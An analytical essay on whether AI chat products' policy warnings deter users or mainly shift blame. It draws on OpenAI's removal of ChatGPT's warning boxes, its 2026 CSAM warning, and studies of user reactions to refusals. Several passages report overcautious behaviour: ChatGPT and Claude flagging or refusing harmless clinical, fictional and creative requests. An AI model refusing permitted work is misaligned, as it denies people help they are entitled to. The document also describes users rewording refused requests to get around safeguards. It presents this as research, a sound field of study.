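# Policy warnings in AI chat products: do they change what users do, or only shift blame?

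## What a policy warning is, and how to tell whether it works

AI chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have rules about what people may ask of them, and both companies sometimes warn users that a message seems to break one. Typically, a user sends a request and a classifier gives it a high score. A classifier is a program that scores how likely text is to belong to a category such as threats or malware. A box then appears saying that the content may violate the company's usage policies. The user can give up, resend the message, reword it, try another product, or ignore the warning and carry on.

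A policy warning is a message from the product, separate from the model's answer, that a request or account breaks or may break the rules. ChatGPT's orange boxes were a familiar example. Anthropic also warns users when it believes their prompts violate its policy, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Such warnings may keep people within the rules, or they may change behaviour little and mainly create a record that the company warned the user. Few researchers have tested either possibility on a chat product, so most of the evidence comes from older kinds of warning, such as notices on social platforms, browser security pages and messages to people searching for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

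### Refusals, blocks, suspensions and disclaimers

A classifier's flag does not always lead to a warning. OpenAI scans prompts, answers and uploads with automated tools, and when they find a problem, it typically either warns the user or blocks the model from responding, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. A block withholds the answer, with or without an explanation. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* describes similar filters, and more sensitive ones that the company may apply temporarily to people who repeatedly break its policy. Anthropic can also steer the model's reply without showing the user a notice. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that when a classifier detects possible spam, for example, the company can add instructions to the system prompt, the background text that guides the model.

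A refusal is the model's own reply declining all or part of a request. On the screen it looks like any other turn in the conversation, but refusals are less uniform in the data. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded GPT-5 refusals both as ordinary sentences and as structured flags or error codes, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek's service often returned an error reading "Content Exists Risk". Models also put cautions inside answers they do give. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked models about books that people had tried to remove from American libraries. The models declined in only 0.07% of cases, but they used warning language 8 to 15 percentage points more often than for other books. Those cautions are not policy warnings, because they concern the book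 and do not accuse the reader of anything.

Unlike a warning, a suspension takes away access. OpenAI distinguishes in its help pages between an account warning, which leaves the account open, a temporary suspension, and permanent closure, which may follow if violations continue. Anthropic also lists warning, suspending and terminating as separate actions, and reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Evidence about warnings has to be kept separate from evidence about suspensions and bans, because if someone stops breaking the rules after losing an account, that doesn't show whether the earlier warning had any effect.

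A disclaimer is standing advice to everyone, whatever they typed. An old Anthropic policy covers both warnings and disclaimers. The company may issue a warning asking for a change in behaviour, and it asks all users to check the model's answers independently.

Some messages are borderline cases of policy warnings. OpenAI runs extra automated checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests and shows a notice while it does so. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that seeing the notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation, but users may still think it does.

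### What a warning could change

The most obvious outcome is persistence, which means making the same kind of request again after a warning or refusal. A related outcome is the workaround, which means rewording or disguising a request so that it doesn't trigger a rule. A company can look for both in its logs, but innocent people do these things too. For *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), researchers gave AI models a set of harmless creative tasks in interactive storytelling. One image model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 mistook four of the prompts for dangerous cyber content. When the researchers tried again, sometimes the repeated request worked, and sometimes they had to add that the content was fictitious. In a log, that looks the same as someone with bad intentions presenting a request as fiction.

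It matters how often a warning reaches someone who broke no rule, which is called a false positive. One user complained in the forum thread *This content may violate our usage policies* that ChatGPT kept flagging clinical terms for symptoms. Precision, the share of warnings that go to people who did break a rule, can be low even when the classifier is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that one message in 1,000 breaks a rule, and that a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it flags 950 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, a precision of about 9%. Appeals are a poor guide to the true figure. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, but many people who wrongly lose an account never appeal, and those who do are not a random sample.

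Displacement means pursuing the same aim on another product or site. It is the hardest outcome for a company to detect, because the company sees only that the user stopped, whether they gave up or switched to a rival's chatbot. Help-seeking, which means following a warning's link to a support service, is easier to count, though a click doesn't mean the user spoke to a counsellor.

Trust in the product also matters. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) found that 29% of user reviews about moderation in generative AI apps complained that harmless prompts were blocked, while 6% said the filters let too much through. People who write reviews are often the annoyed ones, so the ratio between these percentages is more informative than either percentage alone.

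These outcomes can change independently. In *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when Reddit made two controversial communities harder to reach. The flow of new members fell by 79.5% in one and 58% in the other, but levels of misogyny and racism among existing members did not change. The measure would look like a success to someone counting only newcomers and a failure to someone counting only slurs.

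### How a warning might act, and how it might fail

Some people break a rule only because they don't know it, so the simplest way a warning can work is by telling them. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lets first-time offenders clear a strike (a recorded violation) by taking a short course, and surveys those who start it. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that nearly half of Facebook respondents said they hadn't known the rule, and over 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post. People trying to clear a strike have some reason to plead ignorance, so the share who really didn't know the rule is probably lower.

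Deterrence works on people who already know the rule. They stop because the act now seems riskier, since the warning suggests that someone is watching and that they could lose their account. A warning could also work by interrupting people long enough for second thoughts, in which case the wording would hardly matter. Or it could remind people of what others find acceptable. An experiment in a public setting supports this last idea. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) cites a test in which a researcher randomly posted community rules at the top of discussions in Reddit's science forum, and the visible rules prevented unruly and harassing conversations. The effect may be weaker in a private chat, which has no audience.

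We can tell the mechanisms apart because they should produce different results. Warnings that work by informing users should mainly affect well-meaning people and need little repetition. Warnings that work by deterrence should become less effective if users learn that ignoring them has no consequences. If a blank box with a five-second delay worked as well as a carefully written message, the effect would come from the pause.

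Warnings can fail through habituation, which means that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. The fullest evidence of this comes from research on browser security warnings. Warnings can also provoke reactance, which is resistance to a message that a person feels as a threat to their freedom. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes it as a drive to restore the threatened opinion or behaviour. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, a study of nutrition advice, notes that reactance goes beyond ignoring a message and can produce the opposite of what the sender wanted. Policy warnings are visibly corrections, and the study adds that the sense of threat is likely to grow with the perceived intention to correct.

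The third danger is that warnings show users which wordings set off the classifier, so a patient user can send variants until the warning stops appearing. In its advice on extra safety checks, OpenAI suggests retrying an allowed request with a narrower scope and without unnecessary exploit details. That helps honest security engineers but also gives dishonest ones some idea of what to trim, although OpenAI adds that new wording does not change whether it allows the request. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a case from Instagram, which banned 17 tags that users attached to posts promoting eating disorders. Users then created variant spellings and used them more than the originals, on more harmful posts. Because Instagram banned tags rather than warning individuals, the case shows how readily workarounds arise but is not evidence about warnings in particular.

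### Why "most never do it again" proves little

As evidence that their warnings work, companies tend to cite the share of warned users who don't break the rules again. YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* (2019) said of its strikes "And it works", because 94% of those who received a first strike never got a second. YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* (2023) reported that more than 80% of warned creators never violated the rules again. Bickert (2023), in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, reported that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days, and concluded that most people respond well to a warning and explanation.

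A 1979 television documentary also showed a 94% success rate: of 17 young delinquents whom prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey had tried to frighten out of crime, 16 stayed law-abiding for three months. The programme, Scared Straight, spread to more than 30 jurisdictions. Then a researcher assigned 82 young people to attend or not, and followed them for six months. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, report that 41% of those who attended committed new offences, against 11% of those who did not. By the documentary's measure, 89% of the young people who did not attend would have counted as successes. The trial was flawed because three of the eleven referring agencies did not assign their cases properly. But Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs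 for preventing juvenile delinquency*, a review of nine trials with 946 participants, pooled the seven with usable figures and found that the visits raised the odds of offending by a factor of about 1.7. Without the New Jersey trial, the factor was still 1.47.

A high success rate can occur whether warnings help, do nothing, or make matters worse, so YouTube's rate doesn't show which of these its warnings do. Many people who break a rule do so once, by accident, and would not have done it again anyway. Others get caught at their angriest and then calm down. Some leave the platform. And "never violated again" means that the company never caught them again, so the figure also includes people who found a way to avoid detection.

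The right comparison group deals with much of this. Meta's *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* reports that people who cleared a strike by finishing a course about the rules became less likely to break them. But those people chose to take the course, so they were probably more willing to follow the rules from the start.

A randomised experiment removes that problem. The company randomly chooses a group of users who do not see the warning, called a holdout, and compares what they go on to do with what everyone else does. With enough users, the groups differ in nothing else that matters, so any difference in behaviour beyond chance is the warning's effect. The company should randomise by user and not by message, because one warning may affect everything a person types afterwards. On social platforms, such trials raise an ethical difficulty because leaving some harmful posts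 up exposes other people to them. Chat products can avoid this more easily by blocking the dangerous answer for everyone and withholding only the warning from the holdout.

Where nobody has run an experiment, a difference-in-differences study is often the next best thing. It compares the change over time in a group that got a new warning with the change in a group that did not:

effect = (after − before, warned group) − (after − before, unwarned group)

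If repeat violations fell from 10% to 6% among warned users and from 10% to 7% among unwarned users, the warning's estimated effect is the difference between the two drops, or one percentage point. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the warning, which no one can fully check.

A study by Srinivasan and colleagues shows how much the second subtraction can matter. They studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people argue over opinions and moderators remove comments that break the rules. A removal there counts as a formal warning. In a simple before-and-after analysis of 2,752 removals, users broke fewer rules, swore less, and persuaded more people afterwards. But about 40% of removals took moderators more than two hours, and some users kept commenting in the meantime, unaware that a removal was coming. The researchers could therefore compare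 users whose comment had just been removed with users whose comment was still awaiting removal, measuring how each group's behavior changed over a similar period. In this comparison, only the drop in rule-breaking remained. The users who swore less would apparently have done so anyway. The analysis also covers only people who stayed, and users left the forum somewhat more often after a removal.

Even a sound comparison may not isolate the effect of a warning. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) compared Facebook comments that scored just above and just below a classifier's threshold. Facebook usually deleted comments just above it and warned the users who wrote them, but usually only hid comments just below it. The comments on either side were practically alike, so which treatment they received was close to random.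 Among first-time offenders, users just below the threshold averaged 0.23 further hidden or deleted comments over the next week, and deletion lowered that number by about 0.12. This is strong evidence that deletion and a warning work in combination, but the study cannot show how much the warning contributed because the two came together.

### Testing whether a warning only shifts blame

OpenAI writes in its *Usage policies* (2025), "We hold people accountable for appropriate use of our services". A critic may see a warning as a repeat of that sentence, timed to suit the company. A warning only shifts blame if two claims are true, and both can be tested. The first is that people act the same with the warning as without it, on every outcome that matters. A holdout can settle that. The second is that observers or courts who learn that a warning appeared hold the user more responsible for the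 harm, and the company less. Researchers can test this by giving people the same account of an incident, with the warning included in half the copies, and lawyers can look at how judges have ruled.

Whether a warning changes behaviour and whether it shifts blame are separate questions. A warning might deter many users and also shift blame from the company to those who continue, or it might do only one of these, or neither. The question about behaviour needs more care than it usually gets, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. An experiment with 200 users in each group would usually miss a fall in repeat violations from 10% to 7%. The average effect can also be zero because a warning deters some users and provokes others.

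Shifting responsibility to users is sometimes legitimate. The law often requires a product's maker to warn users of foreseeable dangers, and a maker that does so has met an obligation to them. Someone who reads a clear and accurate warning and goes ahead has made a more informed choice than someone who saw no warning. This is harder to say of a user who has reasonably stopped reading the warnings because the previous eight were all false positives.

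## What ChatGPT removed in 2025 and what it added in 2026

In February 2025, OpenAI removed ChatGPT's orange warning boxes, which appeared on prompts that might break the rules. In November 2026, it introduced a much more severe warning for people who use ChatGPT to look for child sexual abuse material. Users who receive it also lose the conversation and a day's access.

### The orange boxes

Mashable's *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasn't changed* (2025) reported that Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, had announced on X that the warnings had been removed. Romaniuk described them as "orange boxes sometimes appended to your prompts", so they were comments on what the user had typed, separate from the model's reply. Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, also posted that the company had removed many unnecessary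 warnings from the interface. Diario Digital (2025), a Spanish-language news site, reported that the change was meant to make the experience smoother and let people use the chatbot more freely, as long as they obeyed the law and did not harm themselves or others.

Before the change, users complained about restrictions on a wide range of harmless material. Mashable reported that one Reddit user lost a chat over a swearword in a prompt. Success reported that users on OpenAI's developer forum had noticed ChatGPT avoiding celebrity deaths, natural disasters and violent or gory fiction. Another forum user kept getting the warning for clinical descriptions of symptoms.

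But people were complaining about refusals and deleted chats as well as warning boxes. Romaniuk conflated boxes with refusals by announcing the end of the boxes and then, in the same post, asking users for other examples of "gratuitous / unexplainable denials". Users who get a box and a refusal at once have little reason to separate them. The complaints are good evidence that many people found ChatGPT overcautious, but they don't show how often the boxes were wrong.

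Journalists didn't agree on what the boxes meant, either. Mashable took them to indicate a possible violation of the content policy. heise online's *Model Specs* described them as notices that the user had reached a topic the chatbot does not answer, and Success said they flagged sensitive discussions. Only in Mashable's reading is the box an accusation. A user who read it as heise online did would have learned about the product's limits, not their own conduct, and would have had no particular reason to feel deterred. Three press summaries are thin evidence of how ordinary users read the boxes, but they suggest that the message was vague.

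### What the removal could have shown

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mashable that removing the warning boxes did not affect the model's responses, and that the company had only changed how it communicates its content policies. ChatGPT would still show the warning in certain cases. heise online noted that the models still could not give detailed instructions for building a bomb or help violate someone's privacy.

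If the spokesperson was right, OpenAI removed the warnings but kept the refusals, which gave it an unusually good opportunity to measure the warnings' effect. A classifier can keep scoring messages after users stop seeing the result, so OpenAI could have compared the share of users who followed one flagged message with another before and after the removal. A rise would have suggested that the warnings had been deterring some users, while no change would have suggested that they did little to reduce persistence. Mashable reported no figures of this kind.

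A simple before-and-after count would still have been hard to interpret, because OpenAI also published a much longer version of its Model Spec that week, the document that sets out how its models should respond. The spokesperson said the removal of the boxes did not reflect the new document. Fortune (2025) later reported, however, that the February update relaxed the rules on sexual and violent content, in what OpenAI called a move away from "AI paternalism". BGR also told readers that ChatGPT would have more freedom to answer controversial prompts, although guardrails against harmful help would remain. OpenAI had therefore changed its guidance for the model but not its rules for users. People who heard about the new freedom may have tried requests that they would not have tried in January, whether or not the orange boxes were still there.

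OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the boxes by leaving them in place for a small random group for another month. Both groups would have read the same news and used the same models, so only the boxes would have differed. A difference-in-differences comparison between topics that lost the warning and topics that kept it would have been weaker, because OpenAI presumably kept the warning for more serious topics, and people who ask about those may have been changing their behaviour at a different rate anyway.

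The removal of the warning boxes is weak evidence against the suspicion that warnings exist mainly to shift blame. A company that only wanted a record of having warned people would have had little reason to give up an automatic box that cost little to run. But OpenAI's usage policies still held users accountable, and the company could log flagged messages without showing anyone a warning. It may have judged that the boxes annoyed customers more than they protected the company.

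### The warning of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced "interventions that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help" in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), when someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT interrupts the attempt with a warning that explains the consequences and directs the person towards help. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available during the pause. It may respond to further violations with longer restrictions, and may eventually close the account or report the person to the authorities.

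OpenAI consulted Protect Children, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation (a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse), and two academics, Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania and Caoilte Ó Ciardha of the University of Kent. Scanlan independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. His evaluation would be the most useful evidence, but the trial's design and results do not appear to be public, and it is unclear whether the trial took place in ChatGPT.

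Where a warning appears matters because its effect depends on what would have happened without it. Earlier studies of such messages mostly cover people searching elsewhere online, who may ignore the message and still find what they wanted. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse, so a person who sees no warning should still get nothing. To add to the refusal, the warning has to stop the person from trying again, keep them from trying another site, or get them to call a helpline. A message could therefore work well on a search engine and add little in a chat product, or the reverse.

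The new procedure also seems milder than the one OpenAI described a year earlier. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company immediately banned anyone who tried to generate or upload such material, and reported both requests and uploads to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that receives these reports. The two policies may cover different acts, with the pause for people looking for existing material and the ban for those trying to make or upload it. Or some people whom OpenAI would have banned in 2025 may now get their accounts back after a day. Newsroom America's account doesn't make clear which is true.

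Replacing some bans with pauses would affect any comparison between the two years. It would raise the number of recorded repeat violations even if the warning persuaded many people to stop, because nobody can break a rule again from a closed account. The earlier figures would also understate repeat violations. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that some banned users return by opening new accounts, and counting by account records each of them as a first-time offender until investigators link the accounts.

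### False alarms

When the 2026 warning is triggered by mistake, the user loses the conversation, is locked out for a day and is accused of looking for images of child abuse, whereas a mistaken orange box was only briefly irritating. The people most at risk probably include abuse survivors, worried parents, therapists and content moderators, who all have reason to use some of the words offenders use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are aware of part of this problem, and have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses sexual exploitation or abuse. If a classifier misclassified such a disclosure as an attempt to find abuse material, the person would lose the conversation that contained it.

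The same day, OpenAI released some accuracy figures for a different tool, a new image classifier that it offers free to vetted organisations. The classifier should flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, so a flagged image is about twice as likely to show abuse. That is a real improvement, but a doubling could take precision from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. Early partners' results give a better idea of the actual precision. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts AI image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The other three may not all have been mistakes, since a company may have reasons not to ban someone whose upload broke the rules.

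None of these numbers measures how often the new warning reaches the wrong person. The classifier checks images, but many attempts to find abusive material will consist only of text. A useful figure would be the share of warnings that trained reviewers judged correct in a random sample of the conversations. Appeals would be a particularly poor substitute, because an innocent person may wait out the 24 hours rather than write to a company about such an accusation.

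### What OpenAI asks of developers

Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, where OpenAI handles violations differently. If a user of such an app tries to generate or upload abuse material, OpenAI notifies the developer and gives it a chance to ban that user. OpenAI bans developers who fail to deal with a persistent pattern. This is also a warning backed by a threat, but it goes to a business that can take a definite step to fix the problem.

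OpenAI's developer guidance, *Build with child safety in mind*, says developers are responsible for ensuring that their users comply with the law. It recommends warning people who attempt behaviour related to abuse material, and refers developers to Stop It Now, a prevention programme, for advice. It lists warnings outside the basic checklist, among measures to consider "when you are ready to do more", while its advice on enforcement includes permanently banning offenders' accounts. OpenAI evidently regards warnings as a supplement to blocking, detection and reporting, and does not suggest that a developer could meet its responsibility by displaying one.

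In the same guidance, OpenAI advises developers of riskier products, including those that generate images, to test their safeguards regularly and track outcomes. ChatGPT generates images, so by this advice OpenAI should be measuring the effects of its new warning.

### Separating the words from the penalty

If OpenAI measured repeat attempts and found that fewer people try again, it would know that the procedure works as a whole but not which parts are responsible, because the message, the loss of the conversation, the pause and the threat of harsher penalties all come at once.

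Each part could reduce repeat attempts differently. The explanation of the consequences might deter people who had thought nobody was watching. The offer of help might reach someone who already wanted to stop. A day without access gives an impulse time to fade, whatever the message says. Deleting the conversation might work without changing anyone's mind. In 2025 OpenAI described users who tried to get its models to produce abusive material through fictional role-play and stories. Such users may build up a scenario over many messages, and deleting the conversation forces them to start again.

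The one-day pause also distorts the simplest measure of success, the number of repeat attempts after a warning. If OpenAI counted attempts over the following week, paused users would have only six days in which to offend, while an unwarned comparison group would have seven. At a steady rate of attempts, the warned group would make about 14% fewer even if the experience had not changed what they wanted to do. Counting from the second day for both groups would correct this.

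Anthropic's more sensitive filters for repeat offenders would create the opposite distortion. They flag more of what a person types, so recorded violations could rise after Anthropic applies them, even if the person's behavior hasn't changed. To compare these users with others, Anthropic would have to score everyone's messages with the same classifier.

To measure the effect of a warning's words, a company has to vary them separately from the penalty. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the share of people who try again in the month after the first day.

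| | No pause | 24-hour pause |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a bare notice | 20% | 14% |
| Refusal with the full warning | 17% | 13% |

In this example, most of the fall of seven percentage points between the top left group and the bottom right one comes from the pause. A company that compared only those two groups might well credit its carefully written message instead. The full warning produces a fall of three points on its own but adds only one when the pause is already there, perhaps because both work on the same people, those who are stopped by a small obstacle.

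People whose access is paused will notice and guess at the reason, so every group with a pause needs at least a bare notice. An experiment therefore cannot test a pause with no message, but it can test whether a full explanation, a particular threat or an offer of help works better than a line saying that access will return tomorrow. The company would block the abusive answer for every group. It could also give everyone the link to specialist support and vary only the rest of the text, so that nobody went without help because of the experiment.

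Sample size is the harder obstacle. With the figures in the table, a company would need about 440 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the seven-point effect of the whole procedure. To detect the one point that the full warning adds to the pause, it would need about 18,000 in each group. ChatGPT may have enough users for that, but few smaller products will. A trial of ordinary size could therefore show that the procedure works without showing whether the wording matters.

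Even a trial that separated all the parts would record only what people did on ChatGPT. A pause may make people more likely to switch to another chatbot, because it shuts them out for a day while they still want what they came for. OpenAI has begun to take part in Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme in which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. If members compared warned and unwarned users, they might detect some who moved from one member's product to another's. But they would miss anyone who switched to a service outside the programme or to a model running on their own computer.

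## Experiments on how users respond when a chatbot says no

Most of the direct evidence from AI chat is about refusals, and almost none is about separate warnings. Researchers have asked people how satisfied they are with a refusal, counted which of two answers they prefer, and checked logs to see what they typed next. These studies are still useful because a refusal interrupts a user much as a policy warning does. But a refusal doesn't necessarily imply that the user broke a rule, and it rarely puts their account at risk.

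### Refusals that plead ignorance

In February 2026, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 American adults each read 18 general questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers from an AI system. Participants rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5. For each question, the researchers prepared a correct answer, a plausible but invented answer, and a refusal. One group of participants saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. In each pair of groups, one read only that the system was unable to answer, while the other also read a reason, either that the system had found too little relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

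In all four groups that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with invented ones, and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the invented answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale, so they often preferred an answer they partly doubted to no answer at all. But they hadn't chosen the questions, and nothing depended on the answers. Someone asking about their own medication might rate a false answer and a refusal differently.

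Giving a reason for refusals helped when they were rare, though satisfaction with them stayed low. Among people who saw two refusals, it rose from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. Among people who saw four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Across all 18 answers, people who saw two refusals with reasons were still slightly less satisfied on average (3.21) than people who saw no refusals (3.38).

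The experiment can't show whether explanations stopped helping because four refusals were too many or because the reasons were repeated. Nahar and colleagues used only two reasons, so people who saw four refusals read each reason twice, and an explanation may be less convincing the second time. This matters for policy warnings because a company that shows everyone the same standard text could vary the wording more easily than it could reduce the number of flags.

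Refusing some questions did not make people trust the system's other answers more, and all five groups judged those answers about equally accurate. Overall ratings, which covered trust, competence, usefulness and willingness to use the system again, also did not differ significantly between groups. However, people with a strong dislike of ambiguity rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did.

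This is mildly reassuring about trust, but it covers a session of about 17 minutes and refusals that blamed only the system's limitations, such as "I found conflicting information." A policy warning suggests to users that their request may be the problem, and they could reasonably resent that more.

### Refusals on ethical grounds

Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that they do. On this site, people type a prompt, read replies from two AI models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. The study used a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from refusals on technical ones, such as having no access to live data, and to identify disclaimers, where the model voiced a concern but attempted the task.

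| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones. They did even worse against ordinary answers, winning 4% of the time, compared with 13% for technical refusals.

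The ethical reason itself may not explain the lost votes, because models give the two kinds of refusal to different requests. Someone who asks for today's gold price may well know that a model can't look it up, while someone who asks for a rude joke may see one from the other model. Pasch also found that people judged ethical refusals less harshly when the prompt was highly sensitive, and when the refusal was detailed and stuck to the subject. The penalty is probably larger in Chatbot Arena than in ordinary chat products, where users don't see a more permissive model's answer beside the refusal.

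In the row for ethical disclaimers, replies that raised an ethical concern and then did the task won about as often as ordinary answers, so voters who disliked refusals seem to have objected mainly to not getting an answer. Users might not mind much if a policy warning appeared next to a full reply. That is only a guess from 1,235 replies, and their disclaimers were usually about the topic, whereas a policy warning is about the user.

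An experiment can show people different replies to the same request, so that differences between requests don't affect the comparison. An early study of this kind was *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* by Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), with about 105 participants. According to Nahar and colleagues, people found brief denials without a reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative ones.

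In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three refusal styles from that study and added a fourth. The 480 American participants each rated eight replies, 3,840 in total, on seven-point scales. The chatbot could refuse flatly, refuse with a reason, refuse and point to something related, comply partially by giving general information that the user couldn't act on, or comply in full. Before each exchange, the researchers assigned the participant a motive. For a request for classic jokes, for example, the motive might be to compile a light-hearted coffee-table book or to find material to offend people.

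People liked full compliance best, whatever their assigned motive. Among the alternatives, they clearly preferred partial compliance, which lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Giving a reason or redirecting the user lowered them by an amount in between. Whether a reply matched people's expectations explained much more of their reaction than their assigned motive did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into how models decline and less into detecting harmful intent.

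Partial compliance is a poor model for a warning, however. The researchers define it as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and contains no explicit refusal. Users may like it because they don't notice that the model has refused. If they don't notice, they can't learn the rule, be deterred by it, or complain that the model misunderstood them. Hiding the refusal works well for avoiding annoyance, but it removes most of the ways a message could change what users ask for.

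Participants were also only pretending to have malicious motives, and Zheng and colleagues could not check whether they stayed in character. Somebody who pretends to want offensive jokes for a few minutes loses nothing when the model declines, so the result is weak evidence of how a person with a real and strong wish to cause harm would react.

### What people type next

Ratings don't measure whether users try again after a refusal. Nahar and colleagues fixed the replies in their experiment in advance, so participants could not rephrase a question. Pasch excluded conversations with more than one turn, partly because users might be trying to get around the model's rules in them. The best evidence on persistence comes from logs of real conversations.

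Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared users who were refused with similar users who got an answer. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an identical one in another. Kireyev matched conversations that opened with nearly identical, somewhat risky requests, adjusted statistically for remaining differences in content and risk, and measured whether the user sent another message in that conversation. The logs came from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and gave precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group.

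For seven of the 13 models, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. For the other six, there was no clear effect. The adjustment made a large difference in some cases. With Koala, an early open model, users were 21 points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap was only about 3 points after adjustment. People who open with risky requests tend to write fewer follow-ups whatever the model replies, so a comparison without the adjustment would have overstated the effect of refusals.

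The effect also seems to depend on the user. A refusal from the same version of GPT-4o led to a 7.6-point drop among WildChat's general users and a 2.9-point drop in a sample chosen for its risky requests. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but a smaller drop in the risky sample makes sense if people with riskier requests are more determined.

An AI model sorted all 3,046 follow-ups that users sent after a refusal. Of those that contained text, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% escalated, for instance by threatening or trying to manipulate the model. After an answered request, only 6.5% of follow-ups escalated. This comparison is not adjusted the way the main estimates are, and part of the gap probably exists because refused requests were riskier to begin with.

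These percentages cover only users who wrote again after a refusal, so they make persistence look more common than it was. Kireyev's counts imply that the models refused about 22,200 opening requests across the 13 groups, and that users wrote again after about one in seven of those refusals. So users made another attempt in the same conversation after a little over one in ten refusals.

The rest may not have given up, because the study would count a user who opened a new conversation and asked again as having left. This must have been easy to do, since between 34% and 96% of conversations in the WildChat groups came from network addresses that appeared more than once. A company that wants to measure persistence should therefore follow each account across conversations.

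Among WildChat users of GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages after a refusal were repeats with no new text, and in a spot check the model often went on to produce what it had just refused. When people find that a refusal depends partly on chance, they have good reason to try again, and a warning shown beside it would lose credibility.

Kireyev treats a lost message as bad for the business, but for a company trying to prevent misuse it may be a success, since the person has at least stopped asking in that conversation. Which is right depends on whether the request was really harmful, and a risk score can't show that. The users were also unusual, because both collections come from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, some of whom push against a refusal to see what happens. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 to 2025, so the models are well behind current ones.

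### Students who reword and students who leave

In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates, which contained 10,536 messages written between December 2022 and January 2024. One of their categories, "stated limitations", covers replies in which ChatGPT said it couldn't do something. These were mostly limits of ability, such as lacking current information or personal experience, not policy refusals.

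One student, preparing for a job interview, asked ChatGPT why it was qualified for a post in a residential building. It replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer such a question and got an outline, then asked for a sample answer and got one. A company might log this as a workaround, though the student had only clarified the request. Another student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book. When it explained that it couldn't see the images, the student replied with a one-word insult and the conversation ended.

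The histories don't contain enough information to tell which kinds of people reword and which leave, and Ammari and colleagues had no measure of how experienced the students were. Their two estimates of how stated limitations related to later use seem to conflict. Students who met more stated limitations in one week used ChatGPT less the next week, but over the whole period, stated limitations were associated with a much lower risk of giving up ChatGPT (hazard ratio 0.03).

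A hazard ratio compares the chance of stopping in a given week among people who have not already stopped. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 0.5 means half the chance. A ratio of 0.03 means the chance of stopping was 97% lower for each step up in the measure. Read literally, this result means that being told "I can't do that" made students almost certain to stay.

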